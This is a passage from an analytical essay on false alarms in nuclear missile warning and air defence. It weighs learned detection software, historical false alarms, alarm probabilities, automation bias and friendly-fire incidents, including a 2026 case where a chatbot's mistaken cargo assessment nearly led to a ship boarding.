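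A learned component that first detects the signals could cause both kinds of error, and the Space Force may now have one. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley in Colorado accepted new data-processing software for FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), the Space Force's new ground system for infrared warning satellites. The developer, SciTec (2025), claims that the software includes "AI/ML throughout the stack" and makes the system much more sensitive, so that it detects "more and stealthier threats sooner".

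The official announcements don't mention AI or machine learning. Space Systems Command, which buys the system, cites better sensor processing, longer tracking and faster detection. Space Operations Command, which runs it, cites speed and accuracy. The commands may simply have left AI out, since SciTec knows its own code better and has more reason to promote it. But the public claim that learned software helps to detect missiles in the live American system relies on the vendor's statements. The phrase "throughout the stack" also leaves unclear whether the learned parts clean up images, find launches or sort tracks, which would fail in different ways.

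SciTec gives no false alarm rate to accompany its claim about sensitivity. Stengel's remark that more sensitive sensors bring more false tracks also applies to more sensitive processing, unless the software has become better at telling real tracks from false ones.

FORGE will also have to handle considerable distribution shift, because a rocket looks different to each of the sensors that supply its data. Space Operations Command says FORGE will support both the older satellites and new ones in geostationary, polar, medium and low orbits. Since the 2025 acceptance, SciTec has added data from a new satellite with a wide field of view, and its president claims that AI and machine learning process data "across all orbits in real time". Space Systems Command awarded the $259 million contract for this work in April 2025.

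Radar shows less sign of moving to learned detectors. In December 2025, Combat Forces Command took over the warning role of a new long-range radar in Alaska and described the radar's software as "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms". The phrase suggests conventional methods, though it doesn't exclude learned ones. If radar keeps its fixed rules while satellite processing moves to learned detectors, the two sensors would be less likely to share a software error.

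The Pentagon's most ambitious plan so far is for software that would combine sensor data with classified intelligence, but it is still only a request. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, invited companies to propose designs in September 2026. In *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, DIU asks for alerts with confidence scores for "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows", so the same product could be used with any level of human control. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the effort to wars in which crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. It also mentions recent partnerships on AI for missile defence between Northrop and Camgian and between BAE and Scale AI.

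Some of DIU's requirements address the weaknesses of learned detectors. Companies must show where the data came from, make the software's reasoning transparent, and document the training and test data for the government. An officer could use the record of data sources to see when a high score is based on only one satellite.

Other requirements may make testing harder. DIU wants the software to update its models of weapons' performance in real time, and it favours products that can automatically retrain in service. It also favours, but does not require, the ability to validate performance against realistic test cases and the use of synthetic data to evaluate future threats.

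The request requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. It gives companies preparing a first proposal no maximum rate for false alarms or missed detections, though DIU may specify those later or in classified documents.

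## How likely false alarms are and what one alarm proves

When an officer receives an alarm, the chance that the attack is real depends on the detector's error rate, how rare attacks are, and what other evidence people have. That other evidence varied a lot among the best-known false alarms.

| Alarm | Cause | What the system reported | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1960 | Radar echoes from the rising Moon | Dozens of missiles | No predicted impact points; Khrushchev was in New York |
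| US, November 1979 | Simulated attack data on live displays | A mass attack | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| US, June 1980 | A faulty chip in communications equipment | 2, 200 or about 2,000 missiles, depending on the screen | The sensors had detected nothing and the screens disagreed |
| Soviet Union, September 1983 | Probably sunlight reflected from clouds | Five missiles | The attack seemed too small; radars detected nothing |
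| Russia, January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket | One missile, possibly from a submarine | The rocket was heading away from Russia |

### Errors in the sensors

The 1960 alarm came from a new radar in Greenland. It reached level 5, which supposedly meant a 99.9% likelihood of attack, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, quoted in *Man and Machine* (Ahuja, 2013). Engineers had designed the radar for objects up to 3,000 miles away, and the Moon is about 80 times as far away. A radio pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so the computer probably matched each echo to a later pulse and placed the Moon much too close.

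The map at headquarters should have shown where the missiles would land, but it showed nothing. NORAD's deputy commander also knew that the radar had been operating for only four days, and he thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack while its leader was visiting the United Nations.

Stanislav Petrov was in command of the bunker near Moscow that checked alarms from the Soviet warning satellites shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The computers reported a launch from the United States, and then four more. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) offer what they call a guess at the cause of the false alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which Soviet engineers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. That night the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the Sun were in line, and high clouds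 may have reflected sunlight into the sensor.

Petrov doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles. He also knew the software well because he worked on its algorithms. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that the system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that the ground radars, which he trusted more, showed nothing unusual.

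The radar evidence was weak at first. By Forden and colleagues' figures, a missile's flight lasted about 30 minutes and Soviet radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, so they could not have detected even a real missile for the first 15 minutes or so. The small number of missiles suggested a false alarm at once, but only on the assumption that the United States would attack with many. That reasoning would work less well against a country that planned limited strikes, and it would have wrongly pointed to a real attack in 1979 and 1980, when American screens showed about 2,000 missiles. Petrov later said he had never been sure the alarm was false.

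Experts disagree about how close the Soviet Union came to launching. Blair considered the alarm the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war, because Soviet leaders expected an attack and were ready to retaliate very quickly. Podvig thinks the Soviets were much further from launching. At least three levels of command above Petrov's centre would have assessed the alarm, and he says Soviet forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. He thinks the General Staff would, at worst, have issued a preliminary command to prepare the missiles.

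Podvig's argument is more specific than Blair's, and it makes it hard to defend the popular claim that one man prevented a nuclear war. But Podvig describes what procedure required, while Blair worried about what frightened leaders might do. Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, wrote in 2000 that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear.

### Errors in the computers

The 1979 alarm happened while NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the usual account, that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff couldn't reproduce the failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board.

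The crews needed evidence from outside the computer, because simulated attacks are designed to look real on screen. They cancelled the alert because neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Low tension between the two countries had also made people sceptical from the start, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out. NORAD then built a separate site for testing software.

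The 1980 error was much cruder. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message formatted as an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A chip started replacing some of the zeros with twos. Podvig's (2023) *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reconstructs what followed on 3 June. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2 missiles and then 200. About two minutes after the first report, the command's duty officer ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared and later showed 2,020. The Pentagon's screen eventually listed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. Officers took 32 minutes to close the last conference call.

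Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were getting different numbers. NORAD itself couldn't see the bad messages because it had no display of what it was sending.

The chip is probably the right explanation, but some questions remain. Podvig observes that it doesn't fully explain why screens showed 6 or 9,000 missiles on other days. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again in tests. After 3 June, technicians installed software to recognise a repeat, but it did not immediately identify the one that came three days later, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

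The date of the most famous false-alarm anecdote is uncertain. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was about to wake the president over a reported attack by 2,200 missiles when another call told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places this in November 1979 and Kimball (2019) in June 1980. The figure 2,200 contains only twos and zeros, which would fit the faulty chip behind the June 1980 alarms, but an earlier call had mentioned 250 missiles, which does not fit that pattern.

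### Real rockets that were not attacks

In January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the radar crews hadn't received the notice. The alarm reportedly reached President Yeltsin and his nuclear briefcase before officers concluded that the rocket wasn't heading for Russia.

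American crews had a similar problem in March 1980, when the Soviet Union launched four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Launches there were common, but Odom (1980) told Brzezinski in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible landing area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

In both cases there was a real rocket. Dual phenomenology offers limited protection against this kind of false alarm, because an infrared satellite and a radar can both correctly detect a rocket whose purpose people misjudge. Radar can still help by showing where the rocket is going.

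### How often alarms happen

Hart and Goldwater give the best public counts of how often American crews had to discuss a signal:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |

Crews therefore assessed a possible threat about 98 times a year. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, the next level up. Three were the simulated attack, the Kuril launches and the faulty chip. In the fourth, in October 1979, a radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a submarine-launched missile. Odom, then Brzezinski's military assistant, got a phone call about it at four in the morning. He found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the few minutes he thought remained, according to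 the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The rate of false alarms therefore ranges from about 98 a year to none, depending on how far up the chain an alarm must go to count. Physical events or changes to the sensors caused all the routine conferences. NORAD's spokesmen thought computers or communications equipment also produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept records of it before June 1980. Such errors caused the two largest American false alarms on the list.

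### What one alarm proves

Suppose a warning system detects every real attack. Let *A* be the number of attacks per year and *F* the number of false alarms per year. Then:

*chance that an alarm is real = A/(A + F)*

If a warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm a year, and an attack comes once in 1,000 years, then 1,000 years will bring one real alarm and 1,000 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore about 0.1%. These numbers are illustrative, since no country has yet suffered a nuclear missile attack.

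Assuming one attack in 1,000 years, a level 5 alarm like the one in 1960 would justify 99.9% confidence in an attack only if false alarms at that level happened about once in a million years. The 1960 radar produced one within days of entering service. Perhaps the 99.9% described how closely the echoes resembled missiles rather than the chance of an attack.

Suppose a second sensor detects every attack but wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. Over 1,000 years, it would confirm one false alarm and the one real attack, so a confirmed alarm would be real about 50% of the time. If a tenth of false alarms mislead both sensors, 100 false alarms would be confirmed, and only about 1% of confirmed alarms would be real.

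| Evidence | Attacks once in 1,000 years | Attacks at a rate of one in ten years, as in a severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1% | 9% |
| Two sensors that share one false alarm in 1,000 | 50% | 99% |
| Two sensors that share one false alarm in ten | 1% | 50% |

The right-hand column shows why context is evidence. An officer is right to take the same signal more seriously in a crisis, as long as false alarms haven't become more frequent too. They might well have become more frequent if the other side is moving its forces or crews have made their detectors more sensitive.

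The result for two sensors depends mostly on shared causes. Let *s* be the fraction of false alarms whose cause affects both sensors, and *c* the chance that the second sensor confirms one of the others by coincidence:

*fraction of false alarms confirmed = s + (1 − s) × c*

With *s* at one in 10, reducing *c* from one in 1,000 to one in a million would raise the chance that a confirmed alarm is real only from 0.98% to 0.99%. Reducing *s* to one in 100 instead would raise it to about 8%.

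Two sensors probably very rarely give false alarms at the same time by pure coincidence. If the radar also gives one false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes, the chance that one is in progress at a given moment is about one in 53,000. When two sensors wrongly agree, there is therefore reason to suspect a common cause, such as a real but harmless rocket or false data that entered the system after the sensors.

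Whether two sensors are independent also depends on how their data reaches the person using it. The simulated attack of 1979 could have looked properly confirmed to an officer who had only NORAD's display. In 1980, warning satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles also sent data directly to the other command posts, but the remaining radars reported only to NORAD. After the chip failure, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to compare the direct data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before sending crews to their aircraft.

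Two sensors of the same type can sometimes be independent enough. Forden and colleagues say that in 1984 the Soviet Union apparently started using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that reflections from clouds, which caused the 1983 alarm, would never affect both infrared satellites at once.

A 1% chance that an attack is real can justify an interception when a wrong shot only wastes an interceptor. But a government that retaliated at 1% would, in 99 cases out of 100, be attacking a country that had not attacked it, and even at 50% it would be wrong half the time.

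### Software that combines the sensors

Machine-learning software that uses both satellite and radar data could greatly reduce the number of false alarms, for example by detecting when a bright spot has no matching radar track but should have one. But it could also make the remaining false alarms look better supported.

Using one sensor's report to cue another can make a false match between them more likely. Suppose a satellite reports a launch and the software directs a radar to search 1,000 cells for the missile. Noise in an empty cell normally crosses the detection threshold one time in a million, so the chance of a false match is about 0.1%. If the software lowers the threshold because of the satellite report, noise might cross it one time in 10,000, which raises the chance of a false match to about 10%. Designers can reduce it again by requiring several matches in a row, but this takes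 time.

Training is another possible source. If engineers train the satellite and radar parts of the software on the same simulated attacks, both may learn the same quirk of the simulator.

The table compares two invented systems, still assuming one attack in 1,000 years:

| | Separate sensors | Learned software that combines them |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | One a year | One in ten years |
| Share of false alarms that both sensors seem to support | One in 1,000 | One in two |
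| Chance that any given alarm is real | 0.1% | 1% |
| Chance that an alarm is real if both sensors seem to support it | 50% | 2% |
| False alarms that both sensors seem to support | One in 1,000 years | One in 20 years |

The new software is ten times better by the usual measure, but false alarms that both sensors support have become 50 times more common, and a president is most likely to act on an alarm that both sensors support. The software would do no worse than the old system on these shared false alarms only if they made up at most one in 100 of its false alarms.

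Nobody seems to have published figures on how often errors in real warning software coincide in this way, so the danger is still hypothetical. Engineers can reduce it by having each sensor reach its own result before the software combines them, but that would give up some of the extra sensitivity that makes combining the data attractive.

Podvig imagines the 1980 alarm with an AI-generated assessment on the screen instead of numbers. He suggests that a call to NORAD might not establish whether the alarm was real if nobody there knew how the software had produced the assessment. In 1980, the random twos on the screen looked like a fault, but software that filled in missing data to make a coherent picture could remove such inconsistencies.

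### Whether people trust rarer alarms more

The event tree for accidental launch showed how too much trust in a better detector could cancel its advantage. Some extra trust is justified, because if false alarms fall from one a year to one in ten years, the chance that an alarm is real rises from 0.1% to 1%, as in the table. The danger is that people go from healthy doubt to near certainty, which a 1% chance does not justify.

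The historical cases give this argument some support. In 1960 and 1983, the officers doubted the alarm partly because the system was new. An officer whose system had run for 20 years without an alarm would not have that reason for doubt. Frequent alarms may also have made people casual about them. American crews held about four routine conferences a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained of "complacency" about false alerts.

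The alarm of 6 June 1980 is evidence against this. Everyone had seen the same fault three days earlier, and NORAD was running its computers in the same arrangement to make the error recur. Strategic Air Command still sent its crews to start their engines, and it stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the Pentagon had closed its conference. But its duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack, so the response may reflect the rules rather than what anyone believed.

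These few cases can't settle the claim. They are also a biased sample, because historians hear much less about alarms that crews dismissed in seconds. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) still warns that users could surrender their judgement to an opaque system in a crisis.

### Estimates of accidental war

In principle, the calculation is simple:

*accidental wars per year = false alarms per year × chance that leaders launch because of one*

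There is some evidence for the first number but almost none for the second. No leader has launched because of a false alarm, but four threat assessment conferences without a launch are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance of launch as high as 53% each time. The absence of any accidental nuclear war since 1960 is stronger evidence. If the risk had been constant, 66 years without such a war would rule out a risk above about 4.5% a year at the same level of confidence, but the risk could still be very high.

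In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler made the best-known attempt to estimate the yearly chance that a false alarm would lead to a nuclear launch between the United States and Russia. They modelled false alarms as random events and used a fault tree to trace how one could lead to a launch. Their estimates ran from roughly 0.001% to 7% a year, depending partly on whether they assumed leaders might launch outside a crisis. The top of the range is 7,000 times the bottom, so the study is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for its estimates. The alarm counts were decades old, Russian data were scarce, and the researchers had to estimate how leaders would respond to a false alarm when no leader had ever launched because of one.

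In the 1980s, the mathematician Linn Sennott studied a more specific danger, that a second false alarm might start before crews had dealt with the first. Hart and Goldwater's counts allow a rough version of the sum. With 98 possible threats a year and an assumed ten minutes to resolve each one:

*98 × 98 × 10/525,600 ≈ 0.18 overlaps a year, or one in about five and a half years*

The denominator is the number of minutes in a year. If a crisis tripled the number of alarms and doubled the time needed to resolve them, alarms would overlap 18 times as often, or more than three times a year. Most overlaps would be harmless, since two odd signals in different places don't look much like an attack. But according to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the false alerts could have been more dangerous if Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time.

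The chip failure is a good reason to doubt that false alarms arrive independently, as both approaches assume. It produced false displays on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. If serious false alarms occurred independently about once a year, the chance of three in any ten-day period would be about one in 300,000. One hidden fault can cause several alarms within days, perhaps in the middle of a crisis, and an average over quiet decades would greatly understate the risk during those days.

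## Whether people can catch a machine's error in the time they have

Nuclear history can't show how often people would act on a false alarm. Laboratory experiments and air-defence accidents offer some evidence that trained people miss a large share of a machine's errors, including errors they had enough information to catch.

### The five steps and how long they take

Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, define meaningful human involvement as a lasting ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" what a system produces. They consider passive monitoring insufficient. To challenge a report, a supervisor must first notice it, then find a reason to doubt it and some way of checking. That gives five steps:

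| Step | What the supervisor needs | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Attention on the right part of the display | Under a second for a loud alarm; perhaps never without one |
| Understand | A picture of what is nearby and how it is moving | 7 to 20 seconds or more |
| Doubt | A reason to think the system may be wrong in this case | Varies |
| Check | A source that doesn't share the system's error | Seconds for a radio call; minutes for a second sensor |
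| Override | Authority, and a control that still works | 2 to 3 seconds for a practised action; longer if a superior must agree |

The best measurements of how long people take to understand a situation and override a machine come from research on automated cars. In 2017, Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people short clips of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants' accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving after 7 to 12 seconds of viewing, but their estimates of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. In a 2019 review of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. Drivers can therefore take control well before they know what is around them.

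An air-defence operator, like a driver, has to judge positions and relative speeds. If the driving figures applied to air defence, an operator who first looked at the display at the start of a 30-second decision window would spend at least 20 seconds understanding the situation, leaving at most ten for everything else. An operator who had been following the display would need less time.

All five steps have to succeed:

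*chance of catching an error = p(notice) × p(understand) × p(doubt) × p(check) × p(override)*

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each is 90%, the supervisor catches 59% of errors. At 80% each, the supervisor catches only 33%, so someone who is fairly good at every step can still miss most errors.

### How attention, trust and skill wear down

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double jump. Their detection rate dropped by 10% to 15% within about half an hour.

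Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching images for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only one in 100 did. A good detector's errors are much rarer than one in 100.

People also watch a machine less closely when its reliability stays constant. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulator while software monitored the engines. People noticed about 82% of the software's failures when its reliability changed during the session, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. A warning system that behaves the same way for years is much more like the software with constant reliability.

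Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead a person to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or to follow the machine's wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both errors in 1999 with 80 students in a simulated cockpit. Students with an automated aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without one responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted it.

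Students with a few minutes' training don't represent warning crews well, but professionals show the same bias. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, showing them suggested ratings supposedly from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

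These figures make the event tree for accidental launch look optimistic, because it assumed that people miss one false report in 100. If officers missed 55%, like the most experienced radiologists, the yearly risk would be:

*0.1 × 0.001 × 0.55 = 0.000055, or about one in 18,000*

That is 55 times the original figure. Officers would probably be more sceptical of a report of nuclear war than a radiologist is of a rating on an ordinary scan, so 55% may be too high. But the radiologists weren't under the pressure of an incoming missile, so it could also be too low.

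In 2024, Horowitz and Kahn published the largest experiment on a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI system, and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI and levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the pattern may not hold for officers. If it does, a short introductory course on AI could make crews more likely to accept its mistakes.

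Holbrook and colleagues added time pressure in two experiments with 558 people, also published in 2024. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then identified one and decided whether to kill the target. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

The US Air Force has also tried AI advice in air-battle planning. Major General Robert Claude said of a 2025 trial that software produced plans in about ten seconds, against 16 minutes for human planners, but that not all of them were workable. His comparison doesn't measure how many of the bad plans a hurried officer would have caught. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with missile-warning crews and a machine-learning detector.

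Loss of skill takes longer to appear. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that the pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact after years of automation, but many had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next without the computer. A 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres found that doctors detected growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so AI may not explain the whole drop.

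The Space Force's false-track software could have a similar effect. If it performed as well as it did in its proof-of-concept study, crews would get about 5,200 fewer chances a month to practise telling real tracks from false ones. The remaining tracks would include fewer of the easy cases that show a new operator what an ordinary false track looks like.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) attributes these accidents to a mix of human and machine failures. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems.

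The Tornado was returning to Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The aircraft didn't answer the battery's electronic identification query, probably because its own equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the aircraft.

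A minute might have been enough to make a radio call, but the battery's communications equipment hadn't arrived, so the crew had no access to the wider radar picture. They had also trained much more to recognise threats than to spot false alarms. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited a little longer, because its flight path was about to change. The crew couldn't have known that, and waiting would have been very risky if the missile had been real.

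The second accident, on 2 April, killed the F/A-18's pilot. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that Patriot computers tracked a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Commanders had ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby after the Tornado accident, so an officer told the battery to bring them to readiness, meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, and once the launchers were ready the computer fired without any further human action.

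In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This might have suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq crews needed to be suspicious even of a fairly accurate system, because the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If Patriot mistook only one sortie in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false targets alongside the nine real ones. Many sorties never came near a battery, so the real error rate per encounter was probably higher.

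Hawley led the Army's internal work on the human causes of the accidents. An Army general described the operators' job to Hawley's team as "23 days of boredom followed by 3 seconds of panic". Hawley concluded that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods, and that putting a person in the chain doesn't by itself create control. The Army had relied on drills, and he wanted crews to have much more practice judging unclear situations. The Army also tended to move operators to other jobs before they became experts.

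### When the machine had the right data

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis computers had recorded an aircraft that was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But some of the crew told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up.

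The crew thought the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter, partly because an operator had picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at the airport. Investigators thought stress and expectation had led people to distort the data without realising it. The display also made it harder to tell whether the aircraft was climbing, because the large screens showed its position but not its altitude, and an operator had to read successive numbers from a small panel.

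About seven minutes passed between take-off and the missile launch, and the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats for much of that time. One officer warned that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain acknowledged him, but nobody checked the altitude again in time.

People introduced the most important error in this case, so supporters of automation can fairly cite it. But Aegis had only recorded data from which someone could have worked out that the aircraft was an airliner; it had not identified it as one. In automatic mode, the result would have depended on whether the rules counted an unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship as a target. The accident is stronger evidence for a display with an obvious climbing or descending symbol than for letting the computer fire.

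### USS Gettysburg in 2024

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its crew ejected, and the second narrowly missed another. Gettysburg had a recently modernised Aegis system and much more advanced sensors than Vincennes had, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

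Several of those sources of information failed at about the same time. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends aircraft a coded query and waits for a reply, had malfunctioned. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. The jets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes all this but also says no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the faults it lists. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that Link 16, the data network connecting ships and jets, had been down for about three hours earlier that night.

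The operators on duty didn't know that the IFF equipment had failed, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A new shift had just taken over. Suppose working equipment fails to get a reply from a friendly jet one time in 100 and never gets one from a missile. Silence then multiplies the odds that a contact is a missile rather than a friendly jet by 100. If the equipment is broken, silence doesn't change those odds. The crew needed to know about the failure to interpret their screens correctly, and the previous shift could have told them in one sentence.

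According to the report, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025), the crew also had "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

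Lack of time doesn't explain the accident well either. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent it. They failed to provide forceful backup, the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames poor cohesion and too little joint training. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the group.

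The second missile is a harder test of the supervisors because they received clear evidence of the mistake. Around the time of the launches, a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". Yet Marine Corps Times reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. Both launches took place within about a minute, so even a good supervisor would have had to act very quickly. Investigators thought the admiral in charge should have stopped the second shot. The War Zone reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The second jet survived because the missile passed behind it.

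The Navy says it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including IFF problems that also affected other ships, and it has introduced 15 training initiatives. The repairs and the training address different steps. Better IFF gives an operator more accurate information, but it won't make a junior sailor more willing to contradict the captain.

### The F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* that US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses". That wording led many people to suspect a surface-to-air missile battery.

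Early press reports pointed to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* (Ryan) relays a Wall Street Journal account that one F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. Officials had not confirmed this. In September 2026, *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported that the Congressional Research Service counted the three jets as friendly-fire losses. This supports friendly fire as the cause but doesn't establish who fired.

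If the early reports are right, human control alone did not prevent the error. A pilot normally has to choose a target and fire each missile, so this pilot would have had three chances to stop. According to a source cited in The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026), Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had recently killed six American troops at a Kuwaiti port. That context made a real attack more likely, but it may have made the pilot less willing to look for signs that these aircraft were friendly.

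The case provides little evidence about automation bias, since nobody has reported that software misidentified the jets. But it is a useful baseline because it shows that frightened people also shoot down their own side. A fair test of an automated defence would compare its mistakes with the ones people make under the same fear.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an American intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) reconstructs the episode from unnamed sources. Two said armed troops were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report and found that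 a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

A special operations analyst had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format that officers trust. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

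The report passed only through people between the analyst and the boarding party, and nobody seems to have stopped it until the last moment. The second use of AI probably made the error harder to catch, because readers are more likely to doubt a rough chatbot answer than a properly formatted report, which looks as if an analyst has already checked it. Several of CNN's sources also thought AI had put pressure on analysts to work faster, and that younger analysts were more likely to trust it uncritically.

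The checkers had time mainly because a ship is slow. At 20 knots it covers 37 km in an hour, so the target wouldn't disappear while someone reread the evidence. Commanders also had to move troops and aircraft into position before anything irreversible could happen, which caused a delay that nobody had planned as a safeguard. They lost little by calling the operation off, since they could probably have boarded the ship later if the report had proved true.

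Officials could also check the chatbot's interpretation against the original intelligence on the manifest, which still existed separately. In missile warning, an officer would do the equivalent by looking at the separate satellite and radar results behind a combined score.

It isn't clear what prompted the final review. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* says there is no information about which checks officials had carried out before the report reached those preparing the operation. The episode is modest evidence that fixed procedures work if one required the review, but it was luck if someone was simply curious. Either way, the review came very late. The evidence it relied on was already available when the analyst wrote the report.

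### When supervision catches errors

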